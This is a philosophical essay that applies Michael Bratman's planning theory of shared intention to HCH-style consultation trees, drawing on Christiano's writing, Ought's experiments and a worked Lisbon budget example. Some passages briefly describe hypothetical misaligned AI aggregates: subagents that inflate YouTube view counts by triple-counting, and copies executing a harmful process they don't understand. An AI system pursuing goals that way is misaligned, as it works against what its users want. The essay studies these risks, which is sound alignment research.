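# Bratman's Conditions for Shared Intention, Applied to Trees of Copies Consulting Copies

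## Consultation trees and Bratman's account of intention

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. It describes a person who answers questions with the help of copies of himself, each of whom has further copies to ask. The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory is an account of what it takes for one person to intend something and for several people to intend something together. Applying the theory to HCH raises the question of whether copies who split up a problem share an intention to solve it, as two friends may share an intention to cook dinner, or whether each only does a small job whose result happens to be useful to another.

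### Hugh and his copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks the reader to imagine a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. Given a question Q, the machine perfectly imitates the answer Hugh would give to Q if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano first posted this definition in January 2016 and later reposted it on the forum LessWrong. He offered it as the most precise way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", and immediately added that it has plenty of problems.

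The definition runs in a circle. Write H(Q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he has machine M at his elbow. HCH is then a machine M such that

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q,

with M on both sides. Richard_Kennaway, a commenter on the post, asked how the recursion ever stops. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on what Hugh does. If he passes every question on unchanged, the equation shrinks to M(Q) = M(Q), which any machine at all satisfies, and the tower of copies never does any work. If he answers what he can, and splits what he can't into smaller questions, then the answers at the bottom fix the ones above them, and exactly one machine fits. Christiano accepted the general point when a third commenter, cousin_it, raised the worry that some solutions might be weird (a "universal answer", say, that brainwashes Hugh into repeating it). Where the questions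 never reach a bottom, he agreed, HCH has a whole class of solutions, and somebody would have to do the work of ruling out the bad ones.

In this report, a consultation tree is any arrangement in which a copy answers a question by asking further copies, who may ask others in turn. HCH is the idealised case, where every copy imitates the same person. The copy that receives the first question is the root. A copy that asks another is its parent, and the copy it asks is its child. Children of the same parent are siblings.

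*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research non-profit that took up Christiano's idea, shows what happens inside a single call by working through the question "What is 351 × 5019?" A human worker has 15 minutes and a text workspace containing the question, a body for her sub-questions and their answers, and a place for her reply. She might write the sub-question "What is 300 × 5019?" A separate worker then opens a fresh workspace containing that question, and can either answer it or ask sub-questions of her own. The second worker's reply, 1,505,700, appears in the first worker's body next to the sub-question. Another call for 51 × 5019 returns 255,969. The first worker adds the two and sends 1,761,669 as her reply. HCH is this scheme with no limit on the number of calls.

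Ought assumes that sub-calls return instantly. If they took real time, the whole tree would have to finish within the root's 15 minutes, which would defeat the purpose. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth describes this assumption as freezing time for the asker until the answer is ready. He also points out that HCH is a family of schemes with two settings, the person and the time each copy gets to think. The 15-minute figure comes from Ought, as Christiano's definition gives no number.

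A copy works for minutes. It remembers nothing of any other call, because a separate instance handles each question and starts from the workspace in front of it. Its only contact with other copies is the question it receives, the answer it returns, and the same exchange with any children it consults. Vaniver notes that a tree proving a theorem could prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches, because the branches can't communicate. In looser designs that Ought describes, workers leave notes for a successor and parents send follow-up messages, and programs that chain together language model calls can allow both. In the plain version, the one-shot tree, each copy gets one question, returns one answer and ends.

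People are interested in such trees because of how much work they might do. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with the questions a reader could answer in 15 minutes at a computer. It then gives the reader 100 fast copies to delegate to, "just as capable and motivated", and gives each of those copies 100 more. After two rounds, 10,101 people are at work, counting the reader. Ought says the contributors "don't know the big picture".

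cousin_it asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could solve if each person had one day and ten queries. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion copies doing some three million years of labour. Christiano guessed that it could do something roughly as hard as getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also pass on references to data without reading it, and acknowledged that most people are less hopeful. cousin_it wasn't persuaded, since a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Nobody has run such a tree, so we can only guess what it could do. But if Christiano is roughly right, a tree could arrive at general relativity even though no copy in it had time to learn the theory.

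### Why anyone asks what a tree intends

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said that by alignment he meant, more specifically, "intent alignment", which a system has when it is trying to do what its user wants. His stereotypical example of misalignment is a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The definition depends on what a system is trying to do, so competence is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment.

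Christiano planned to make a modest assistant powerful by running many copies of it together, which makes alignment a harder question than it is for a single assistant. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable picture of his views, raises the question of why an aggregate of agents should be trusted even if the first agent is aligned. It gives the example of a company that wants more revenue from YouTube. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views as a step towards that. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, increases the number very competently and ends up counting every view three times. Each group is trying to help, but together they are working on the wrong thing. The FAQ also grants that a delegate a hundred layers down will, by default, have a badly distorted version of what the person at the top cares about, and it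 leaves open how to keep alignment intact as capabilities grow.

We can't learn what the whole tree is trying to do by looking into a single mind. The root has fifteen minutes and some answers, and every other copy has only a fragment of the task. "The tree is trying to help Hugh" may mean that each copy is trying to help Hugh, or it may mean something about the copies together. The YouTube case shows that the first can be true when the second is false.

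The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes several answers to the parallel question about human groups. One is that the group is itself an agent with its own intentions. John Searle rejected this and instead gave each member a special kind of intention, a "we-intention", that he took to be primitive. Bratman builds the group's intention out of the members' ordinary intentions, suitably connected, without a group agent or primitive we-intentions. That is the main reason to try his account on a consultation tree. A tree plainly has members, but it is disputed whether it has anything beyond them, so it helps to start with a theory that doesn't need anything more.

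### Intending alone

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman begins with a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan is partial because he has decided to go but not how he will get from the airport to her house. He can't work out every detail now and will know more later, so it makes sense to decide the rest when the time comes.

Even with its gaps, the plan shapes his thinking. He treats the question of whether to go as settled. He now has to work out the means, such as how to get to Boston, and so he looks for an airline ticket. The plan also rules out conflicting options, such as a ticket to Paris for the same days, however attractive Paris might be. For Bratman, intentions are the elements of this planning system. To intend to go to Boston is to have a state that organises later thought and action in this way.

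Three norms govern such states. Consistency requires that a person's plans can, as far as he believes, all succeed together; someone who intends to be in Boston and in Paris on the same evening violates it. Means-end coherence requires filling in a plan as time passes. If Bratman intends to go and knows he must buy a ticket this week to do so, but settles on no way of getting one, he violates this norm. Stability discourages reopening a settled question when nothing new has come up. Without it, a plan made on Monday would be of no use on Thursday, because he would have to make it again.

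Bratman notes that many creatures pursue goals without being planning agents, and that a planning agent may be good at anticipating others and still lack the capacity to act together with them. Both points matter for copies. A copy working on a question is certainly pursuing a goal, but that alone doesn't give it an intention in Bratman's sense. Whether it has one depends on whether some state of the copy does the jobs that the Boston plan does. This test concerns how the state functions, so it applies to a copy with 15 minutes to live just as it does to a professor with a month to plan, though the copy may well do worse on it.

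### Intending together

Searle has a case that shows what a theory of acting together has to explain. When it starts to rain, people scattered about a park all run to a shelter in the middle. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a piece written for that park. The scenes look identical from outside, but only the dancers are doing something together, and on Bratman's view only they have a shared intention.

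Bratman first asks what a shared intention is for. The lecture notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* list three functions, using the example of two people who intend to cook dinner together. The shared intention coordinates their actions, so that they prepare the ingredients in the right order. It coordinates their planning, so that each brings ingredients and tools that go with what the other brings. It also provides a framework for bargaining, so that they can argue about what to cook while taking for granted that they are cooking together. Anything that did all this for a group in the right way could fairly be called a shared intention.

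Bratman then describes a set of individual attitudes that will do those jobs when they work properly. Suppose Ana and Ben share an intention to travel to Boston together. The construction has five parts.

1. Ana and Ben each intend that the two of them travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention that they do so. The intentions interlock.
3. Each intends that they do so by way of subplans that mesh, and by way of mutual responsiveness, in which each adjusts to the other so as to keep the trip on course.
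4. Each one's intention will last, other things equal, if and only if the other's does. Bratman calls this persistence interdependence.
5. All of this is largely out in the open, so that each can know it about the other on the basis of evidence.

Philosophers write J for the joint activity, so the first part reads "each intends that we J". The description of J has to leave open whether people do it together on purpose, because otherwise the account would assume the shared intention it is supposed to explain. "Travel together" here also covers two strangers who happen to sit on the same plane.

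A case from Ludwig (2015), in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, shows the need for interlock. Four neighbours have flats around a courtyard. All four have picked the national anthem for an audition, and each knows this about the other three but doesn't know that they know it too. Each expects the others to practise at six with the windows open, and intends that the four of them sing the anthem together, by joining in. At six they all sing. Each intended that they sing together, but they did not do so intentionally, because nobody's plan treated the others as sharing that intention. In Bratman's own example, Ana intends that she and Ben travel to Boston together, by throwing Ben into the boot of the car.

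Subplans mesh when they can all be carried out together. If Ana intends to paint the whole house green and Ben intends to paint it all purple, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, their subplans do not mesh, and it seems wrong to say that they share an intention to paint it. But the condition concerns what Ana and Ben intend, so they can satisfy it while their colours still clash, provided each intends the plans to mesh and is ready to change them. Plans that mesh by luck are no evidence that anyone intended them to. Ludwig, setting out the full version from Bratman's 2014 book, puts actual mutual responsiveness in a separate condition, which says when people who share an intention go on to act on it together.

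Ana's and Ben's intentions may be persistence interdependent because the trip would be no fun alone, because each needs the other's help to board the plane, or because they have exchanged promises. Whatever its source, this interdependence helps Bratman answer an objection to the first part of his construction. The objection is that a person can intend only what is in some measure up to him, and whether Ana and Ben both travel isn't up to Ana. Bratman replies that if Ana knows that Ben's intention will hold as long as hers does, and that the two intentions together tend to lead to the trip, she can be confident enough that her intending it will bring it about. Ben can reason the same way. Bratman also allows that in special lopsided cases, one person may simply control what the other does and can intend the joint activity on those grounds.

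The last part of the construction was stronger in the 1993 version that the lecture notes quote. It required the conditions to be common knowledge, meaning that both parties know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Bratman's later summary requires only that the facts be accessible "to a large extent". The difference is substantial for copies that have no way to compare notes.

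These conditions would be absurdly demanding if Ana had to think of them all consciously, and Bratman anticipates this complaint. The explicit content of her intention may be no more than "we're going to Boston". The rest can be tacit, held in her dispositions, for instance to keep an eye on how Ben is getting on and to think something like "oh darn it!" when she finds that she has let him down. This makes the conditions much easier to meet for a copy that never writes about its fellow copies in its workspace.

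Bratman's conditions allow Ana and Ben to have entirely different reasons for going, and they don't require the two to owe each other anything. On obligations, Bratman disagrees with Margaret Gilbert, who sees a joint commitment in every case. He imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist that none of them has any obligations to anybody. They still play well together by intending to, adjusting to each other and keeping all this in the open. He thinks people who act together often do have obligations to each other, but any claim that they do needs a separate moral argument.

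In Bratman's construction, the norms on individual planning also support coordination with others. Suppose Ana intends that she and Ben travel together by way of his intention and of plans that mesh, and she learns that he can't manage his luggage. Means-end coherence puts pressure on her to help him, because his taking part is part of what she intends. Consistency puts pressure on her not to book something that would get in his way. If she is an ordinarily rational planner, an intention with this content will push her to coordinate with him without any special group-level norm.

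### What a failed condition proves

Bratman claims that his five conditions are sufficient for shared intention but does not claim that they are necessary, an approach he calls a "strategy of sufficiency". On his account, a consultation tree that met all five would have a shared intention, but we could not conclude that a tree lacked a shared intention just because it missed a condition.

According to the lecture notes, Bratman's 1992 paper offered its conditions as individually necessary as well, but he withdrew that claim in 1997. He remarked then that "for all that I have said, shared intention might be multiply realizable", meaning that there might be several ways to build it. The later summary keeps to this and allows that in some of us different psychological mechanisms could do the work that the five parts do in his model. The list of conditions then describes that work, so when a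 copy fails a condition, we still have to ask whether something else in the tree does the same job. The three jobs from the dinner example are the ones to check. Bratman also limits his account to small groups in which no member has one-way authority over the others, and a tree of askers and answerers may or may not be such a group.

Ludwig thinks the list is too long even as a sufficient condition. He considers people in a high-stakes situation who have the interlocking intentions but think their chances of success are low and don't believe their intentions depend on each other. Suppose the intentions in fact don't depend on each other but last anyway, and the people succeed. They seem to have done it together intentionally. If so, the intentions alone made up the shared intention, and persistence interdependence and common knowledge were extras. He says one could add that everyone wears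 an orange hat and the condition would still be sufficient. He grants that the extras are more closely related to the intentions than hats are, since they help keep the intentions stable.

This seems right about the case as he describes it, and it affects how much each failure should count. If a tree's copies lack common knowledge, or their intentions don't stay coherent over time, the tree may lack only something that supports the structure. The failure is more serious if no copy intends that the joint activity take place, or if no copy's plan leaves room for the others' intentions, because the tree then lacks what both Ludwig and Bratman treat as central.

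### A workshop in Lisbon

An invented example gives the conditions something to work on. A user asks the root whether 30,000 euros will pay for a three-day workshop for 40 people in Lisbon. The root has 15 minutes. It works out that the budget comes to 750 euros a head, which is tight, and that the answer hangs on costs it has no time to look up properly. So it writes three sub-questions:

- What does a room for 40 people in Lisbon cost for three days?
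- What does it cost to bring 40 people to Lisbon from around Europe and put them up for three nights?
- What do meals for 40 people in Lisbon cost for three days?

Three copies open three workspaces. The venue copy splits its question again, asking one child what hotels charge for such a room and another what universities charge. The hotel copy reports 7,500 euros and the university copy 6,000, and the venue copy sends 6,000 up to the root. The travel copy consults no other copy. It estimates 180 euros for a return flight and 80 a night for a bed, a total of 420 per person, and reports 16,800. The meals copy estimates 45 euros per person per day and reports 5,400. The root adds the three answers to get 28,200, replies that the budget is sufficient with 1,800 euros to spare, and ends.

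That makes six copies (root, venue, travel, meals, hotel and university), which together do at most 90 minutes of work. Only the root has read the figure of 30,000 euros. The other five have questions about rooms, flights and food, none of which contain the word "workshop".

Bratman states his conditions for two people and puts aside the complications of larger groups. The six copies here form fifteen pairs. Five of these are a parent and its child, who exchange one question and one answer. The other ten pairs have no contact. The travel copy, for example, can't tell from its workspace that a meals copy exists. J needs a neutral description, as the trip to Boston did, so let J be that the six copies, between them, produce a correct answer to the user's question. That description would also fit six strangers whose separate calculations happened to combine into a correct answer, so it leaves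 open whether the copies have anything more in common than the picnickers running for the shelter.

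## Whether a copy that lasts minutes can intend anything

Every part of Bratman's construction starts from what each participant intends, so none of it applies to a tree whose copies intend nothing. The venue copy in the Lisbon example is a good test case because its task takes more than arithmetic. It has 15 minutes to answer the question "What does a room for 40 people in Lisbon cost for three days?"

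### The venue copy at work

The Boston plan settled a question, ruled out options that clashed with it and raised problems about how to carry it out. Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* treats these as the three roles Bratman gives to an intention. Stability belongs with the first role, because a question that keeps reopening has not been settled.

Suppose the venue copy spends its first two minutes thinking about how to find out what a venue would cost. It could guess from a room it once paid for, look for a price per square metre, or ask what different kinds of venue charge. Once it decides to price a hotel and a university and report the cheaper one, it stops considering whether to guess.

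While writing the question about hotels, the copy remembers that many hotels sell a day package with lunch included. Asking about the package would make sense if the copy only wanted a hotel price. But it can't compare a price that includes lunch with the price of a room alone, so it asks only about the room. It has ruled out an attractive option because the option doesn't fit its existing plan, much as Bratman rules out the ticket to Paris.

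The copy knows neither price and has no time to look up both, so it writes two sub-questions. It hasn't decided what to report if the two figures are nearly equal, or if Lisbon's universities don't rent rooms to outsiders, but it can decide that when it has the answers. They are 7,500 and 6,000 euros, and it reports 6,000. If it thinks of a restaurant's back room halfway through, it carries on, because it has learned nothing new. If the university answer had been that everything closes for August, it would have had good reason to reconsider, and Bratman's norms would have allowed it to.

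In this story, the venue copy intends, in Bratman's full sense, to answer its question by comparing two prices. The story is invented, but people at work make plans this small all day. Other copies in the tree may do less. The meals copy, which multiplies 45 by 40 by 3 and sends 5,400, may decide and act at once, with no means to work out and no plan to keep to.

Ought's workers are people, so they plan if anyone does. Christiano, however, defines HCH only by its answers, which have to match Hugh's. A machine might match them by going through something like Hugh's thinking or, in principle, by looking up each question in an impossibly large table. The table would also return 6,000 euros, but no state in it would settle anything or rule anything out. Bratman's account concerns what a state does, so a copy that intends something and one that doesn't can give the same answer. Only a copy that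 works through the question roughly as Hugh would can pass the test.

### Short lives and weak plans

A copy that lasts only 15 minutes can still have stable intentions, because stability is a tendency not to reopen a settled question without new information. A man who decides in the morning to phone his sister in the evening, and dies at noon, did intend to phone her. Someone who lives to ninety may lack this tendency and change his mind every ten minutes. A copy that went from hotels to restaurants to guessing, spending a minute on each, would fail the test because it kept reopening the question rather than because its life was short.

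If anything, a copy has more reason than most people to leave settled questions alone, because the limits that lead Bratman to leave his travel plans partial are even tighter for a copy. If a copy lasts fifteen minutes, one minute spent reconsidering its approach uses up a fifteenth of its life, while a professor with a month to plan a trip would hardly notice the minute.

A copy with such a short life may still not need intentions. Asarnow describes a weaker state, a volition, which is a decision to act now or in the very near future. He argues that agents that pursue goals without planning, such as small children and some animals, can still act together. A volition is more than a desire because it comes from deciding, settles the question for the moment, and leads the agent to act unless something gets in the way. It also lasts for a short time. But it falls short of an intention in Bratman's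 sense. No norm requires the agent to keep to a volition as such. The agent still notices the alternatives and may act on a desire for one of them, so a volition doesn't protect against temptation. A volition also only ever concludes reasoning, so the agent doesn't go on to reason from it about means. Asarnow leaves open whether volitions are a kind of intention or something else.

If the venue copy had only volitions, it would decide to ask about hotels, ask, and read 7,500. It would then look at its workspace and decide what to do now. It might ask about universities, and its workspace would then look exactly like that of a copy with a plan. Or it might notice that it already has a usable figure and send it. A planning copy may be tempted to do the same, but it has decided to compare two prices and still needs the second. If the copy without a plan sent the 7,500 euro figure, the root would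 give the user a total of 29,700 instead of 28,200, leaving 300 euros to spare instead of 1,800.

It is hard to tell from a copy's output whether it has a volition or a plan. A volition is enough for a copy that answers in one step. A parent that asks several questions and combines the answers does better with a plan, and a copy of a person who normally plans presumably makes one.

### When the worker changes during the wait

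All this assumes that the venue copy still exists when the answers come in. In the ideal tree it does, because sub-calls return at once and its plan doesn't have to last through a wait. With human workers, the person answering the hotel question needs up to 15 minutes, and the system has to do something with the venue worker in the meantime.

Ought considers three arrangements. The first is to stop the venue worker's clock while she waits, but she would go on thinking and so get more than her 15 minutes. The second is for her to write a small program that combines the answers, for example "return the smaller of the two", and leave. That is a plan of a sort, but it is not partial in Bratman's sense, because nobody remains to use judgement if the universities turn out not to rent rooms. Ought prefers the third, in which a different worker takes over after each sub-call.

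Rui, the first venue worker, reads the question, decides to compare a hotel with a university, writes the question about hotels and leaves. Sofia, the second, opens the same workspace and finds only the original question, the question about hotels and the answer, 7,500. Ought accepts that this process destroys the worker's internal state and calls it "probably acceptable" if workers can add notes. Without a note, Sofia doesn't know that Rui meant to compare two prices, and she may simply send 7,500. If Rui has written "compare with a university room and report the cheaper", she asks about universities, and Tomás, the third worker, sees both prices and sends the cheaper one, 6,000.

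The gap between one worker and a series of workers grows if they can overwrite the workspace, because a single worker would have seen every version, while each newcomer sees only the latest. Ought responds that it can probably give up on having a single worker carry a question through several steps, and instead give each worker 15 minutes to choose one change to a workspace. Such a worker makes one decision, carries it out and leaves. She is close to Asarnow's agent with volitions, and any longer plan is in the workspace's text.

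### Plans carried by notes

The simplest design that relies on notes has no sub-questions. Ought calls it iteration and writes the case of three workers as

f(x, n=3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

H stands for a human worker with 15 minutes. She receives the problem x, the number of calls that remain after hers, and whatever the previous worker left. The innermost H in the formula works first, starting from a blank page, written "init".

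Suppose Rui, Sofia and Tomás get the whole workshop budget this time. Rui sees the user's question, the number 2 and a blank page. He works out that there are three costs to find, estimates 6,000 euros for the room, and writes that the next worker should price the travel and the last should price the meals, add everything up and compare the total with 30,000. Sofia sees the question, the number 1 and Rui's notes, and adds 16,800 for travel. Tomás sees the number 0, so he knows nobody comes after him. He adds 5,400 for meals and answers that the budget is enough. The work took 45 minutes, and the plan to find three costs and add them lasted for nearly all of it, although no worker was there for more than 15. The notes have to be short enough to write and read in that time, because if Sofia needs ten minutes to read what Rui left, she has only five for the travel.

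Velleman's *How To Share An Intention* (1997) gives a reason to think that an intention could have lasted as long as the plan did. It starts from Searle's view that an intention is a representation that causes an action partly by representing itself as the cause of it, and Velleman sees no reason why such a representation must be in somebody's head. He imagines a man who would like to go for a walk but is too lethargic to get out of his armchair. The man says, "I'm going out for a walk." If he doesn't go, he will have said something false, and his dislike of that may be enough to get him out of the chair. He will walk because he said so, and he means people to understand him that way, so he isn't predicting a walk that was going to happen anyway. Velleman concludes that the remark can itself be an intention, and that an intention can also be written. He uses this to argue that two people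 can literally share a single intention, but spoken and written intentions don't require two people.

A remark is over in a second, so something else has to keep the decision in force until the walk. For Velleman, that is the man's memory of what he said, his wish to make it true, and some idea of how much time he has. Velleman calls this remaining decided and counts it as a way of still intending. Sofia has a version of each. She can't remember writing Rui's notes, but she has them in front of her, and she can tell from the number in her call how much time is left in the series. She may care less about making Rui's words true, though, than the man in the armchair cares about making his own true. A copy of Hugh is more likely to share the man's motive, because when it finds a plan in Hugh's style, argued as Hugh would argue it, it may well treat the words as its own.

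In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) offer a different kind of support. They defend active externalism, the view that parts of a person's mind can lie outside the skin. The more contentious part of their argument, according to the philosopher Brie Gertler, is the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease. He writes in a notebook the kind of thing most people would remember, and looks it up when he needs it. Clark and Chalmers hold that this information "functions just like the information constituting an ordinary non-occurrent belief", meaning a belief that someone has but isn't thinking of at the moment. If Otto's notebook can hold his beliefs, it is hard to see why it couldn't hold his plans. If he writes down that he will visit his sister on Tuesday, reads this on Tuesday and goes, he seems to have intended it all along.

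Otto remains the same man even when his record changes. In *The Notebook*, a short story about him in Philosophy Now, his nephew gives him a laptop and he copies the contents of the old notebook into it. In Ought's series of workers, by contrast, a different person takes over the record each time. Even if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, it doesn't follow that a stranger who picks it up acquires Otto's plans.

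The main argument against treating the notes as an intention is that Sofia may use them only as advice. When she opens the workspace, she reads a report of what Rui thought best. If she asks herself whether pricing the travel next is sensible and concludes that it is, she has formed an intention of her own. The man in the armchair will walk because he said he would, whereas Sofia would have priced the travel anyway if she had thought of it. Bratman's norms also seem to stop applying at the handover. Someone who drops his own plan for no reason is unstable in the way Bratman criticises, but if Sofia drops Rui's plan for no reason, she may be uncooperative or careless without going back on anything she had settled.

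A doctor who comes on duty at night may find from a chart that a patient is on the third day of a seven-day course of antibiotics. She gives the next dose without repeating the diagnosis, though she would reconsider if the fever came back. She treats the matter as settled even though a colleague settled it, and this is stability in Bratman's sense, extended over a change of shift. Another doctor might use the same chart as one piece of evidence and diagnose every patient afresh each evening.

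Whether a note is an intention seems to depend on what its readers are disposed to do, so we can't tell just by reading the note. This fits with Velleman, who requires an intention to have the right effect as well as the right content. On his view, the words "I intend to take a walk" are not an intention if they have no tendency to get the speaker walking. Where workers do treat notes as settling what to do, each takes over the plan and intends to carry it out for 15 minutes, and the notes keep these short intentions on one course. The series can then do over several hours what Bratman wants a plan to do. It is less clear whether to call the series one intention, since nobody has it for the whole time. Whether copies of Hugh would read notes this way depends largely on habits he had before anyone copied him.

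### Holding to a decision and making it again

Handovers between copies raise a problem that handovers between doctors mostly don't. Suppose Rui leaves no note and Sofia is an exact copy of him. She sees the venue question and a hotel price of 7,500, and because she is his copy, it occurs to her, as it did to him, to check the universities. She has never heard of Rui's plan and has only had the same thought, though to an observer his plan would seem to have survived the handover. Asarnow notices the same effect within a single mind. An agent with volitions is under no norm to stick to them, but if she is rational and reopens a question with the same beliefs and desires, she will not choose differently, so her decision lasts without her holding to it.

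When a choice is close, we can tell whether copies are following an earlier decision or choosing afresh. Say the first worker has to choose between giving prices per head and giving totals, and a fresh copy would pick each half the time. If 20 successors all choose afresh, the chance that they all agree with the first worker is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. If they follow a note of the first worker's choice, the choice lasts. Agreement is much weaker evidence of a plan when the choice is obvious. If 99 out of 100 fresh copies would choose the same way, the choice has an 82 per cent chance of lasting through 20 handovers with no note. A tree in which every copy makes the obvious choice may therefore look well organised although no copy is following a plan.

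Making a choice again also takes time. If thinking it through takes three minutes, 20 successors who each do so use one of their combined five hours.

Following notes is also less reliable than it sounds. Suppose each successor has a 5 per cent chance of reversing a given choice recorded in the notes. The chance that the choice survives n handovers is 0.95^n, which falls below one half at the fourteenth handover and is about 36 per cent after 20. If a plan consists of five such choices, all five survive 20 handovers about 0.6 per cent of the time. For a single choice to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 20 handovers, each successor's chance of reversing it would have to be about half a per cent.

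The 5 per cent figure is made up, and the calculation assumes that the workers' reversals are independent and that no one restores a reversed choice. Real workers would presumably reverse bad choices more often than good ones, which would help. But the calculation suggests how much stability a plan needs if many workers have to carry it on in turn. A parent that keeps running for its own 15 minutes, in a tree where answers come at once, has no handovers.

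### What short-lived workers can understand

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's approach because he thinks short-lived workers would lose understanding even if they respected every note. He made the objection in a critique that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published with Christiano's replies. In conversation, Christiano had told him about people who each live for a single day and pass round the phone numbers of other such people, with nobody having any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese answers by following written rules. In Yudkowsky's view, the system as a whole might understand Chinese, but the person inside could not use that understanding to order the food he likes.

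Yudkowsky imagines people who know only arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by the end of their one day. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an outdated method for training neural networks. He chose it because he knows of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. He can see only one way, which is for the workers to carry out the steps of a program that none of them understands, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Their good character would then not help make the result good, because they couldn't tell what it was for. He thinks longer lives would ease the difficulty, and says that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things. But as he understood the scheme, the copies could not run for a month each, because the training would need too many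 examples of a person's work.

His objection is about alignment, but it applies to intentions too. To plan in Bratman's sense, someone has to fill gaps in the plan and notice when something clashes with it, which requires understanding the plan. A worker whose notes tell him to apply step 14 to the table below can intend to do that, but he can't intend to train a network by a method he has no concept of. Better notes won't help him if understanding them would take longer than his whole life.

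Christiano replied that he hopes to start with weak agents that aren't pursuing anything harmful, combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful aims, and repeat. He doesn't argue that the whole will be aligned just because its parts are. He agreed that aligned agents could end up carrying out a harmful process they didn't understand, and that "then we're back to square one". As for ability, he thinks that even people with little time will eventually converge on good enough answers. He took the disagreement to be about how far thinking can be divided into small parts, and proposed testing simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Such tests would be a fair way to settle their dispute, but they wouldn't show whether anyone in the tree intends the result, because a tree could succeed with every copy intending only its own small piece.

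An experiment with human workers bears on both questions. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), Ben Goldhaber built a web app called Relay for work done in sequence. Ought's existing app, Mosaic, was based on one hypothesis about how to divide up thinking, and Relay was meant to be a simpler and more flexible tool for exploring others.

Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relays on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, each programmer had ten minutes, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, and then handed over to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. A relay ended when a programmer computed the right answer.

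The players started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of combined work. That averages 12 hours per solved problem, but most of the time went into problems that nobody finished, so the average doesn't show how long a solution took. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. The organisers concluded that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person working alone, hedging because they had made no rigorous comparison. Players might also have improved with practice. The experiment is at most weak evidence for Yudkowsky on whether short-lived workers can do hard thinking.

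One player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and needing the full ten minutes just to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a definite task. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem. The player took over that task without having to take up the plan behind it. Players also began to mark up their notes with brackets and crossings-out so that the next person could see what to skip, and on one problem they spent several turns tidying the document and working out what to do next.

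The longest relay passed through 41 players and failed, probably in part because of a mistake in a single line of code. The mistake was hard to find in ten minutes, so the line stayed in the code through every later handover until the last player finished, as a well-kept plan would. But nobody had decided to keep it, and the players who left it alone didn't know it was wrong.

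## Intentions every copy brings from before the copying

The relay programmers had never met, so anything they agreed on had to be in the shared document. Copies of Hugh start with much more in common. A copy remembers nothing of any other call, but it has all of Hugh's memories from before the copying, including whatever he had decided about how to work in a tree.

### A rule Hugh makes on Sunday

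Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes someone who likes wine with dinner but works badly after a second glass. She knows that on many evenings she will want the second glass "just this once", so she adopts a policy of having only one. For Bratman, a policy is a general intention or personal rule. Unlike a decision about tonight's second glass, it covers every dinner. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, calls a policy an open-ended plan for what one will do in any case of a certain description.

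Suppose Hugh knows on Sunday that somebody will copy him on Monday, and adopts the policy "Whenever someone in the tree asks me something, I state my assumptions and answer what the asker needs." The second half is close to what Ought wants from its workers, "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." On Monday, the six copies in the Lisbon example open their workspaces. Each remembers adopting the policy and can see that it applies, without reading a note from anyone.

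The rule can change the result. Suppose the university copy finds a room for 6,000 euros before tax. In a hurry it might report only that figure, but because of the rule it adds that the price excludes value added tax at 23 per cent. The venue copy calculates the price with tax as 7,380 euros, still slightly less than the hotel's 7,500 with tax, and sends 7,380 to the root. The root's total rises from 28,200 to 29,580, and the user has 420 euros to spare instead of 1,800.

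General rules also survive copying better than particular plans. If Hugh had meant to phone his sister on Monday, each of the six copies would wake up intending to make that call, and she might get six calls or none. The rule about questions doesn't cause this problem, because each copy has its own question to apply it to.

It is less obvious that the copy's intention is the one Hugh formed. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1982) imagines a Replica who will "inherit" all his memories and intentions and take up his life where he left off. But people ordinarily intend only their own actions, and Hugh's rule uses the word "I". If a copy is someone else, Hugh could perhaps only predict what it would do, or hope. *Intentions and Personal Identity* (2005) sets out two arguments that it is circular to explain personal identity partly through intentions, but leaves open whether this circularity is fatal.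 Whether the intention is Hugh's is less important for the tree than it seems, because Bratman's test concerns what a state does, and on Monday the copy treats the matter as settled, however we describe what Hugh did on Sunday.

### Keeping the rule with a minute left

The meals copy has a minute left and would like to send "5,400" without explaining how it got that number, just this once. Bratman gives two arguments for why it can be rational to stick to a policy at such a moment, but neither fully applies to a copy.

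His first argument is that a policy represents where a person stands better than a passing preference does, because the policy organises her thought and action over time while the preference concerns only the present. The argument partly applies to the copy, since the rule ties the copy to Hugh's past, but the copy has almost no future for the rule to organise.

The second argument appeals to regret. The diner knows she will regret the second glass tomorrow if she drinks it, and as a planning agent she identifies with how she will see things then. The meals copy ends when it sends its answer, so it will never look back on the shortcut.

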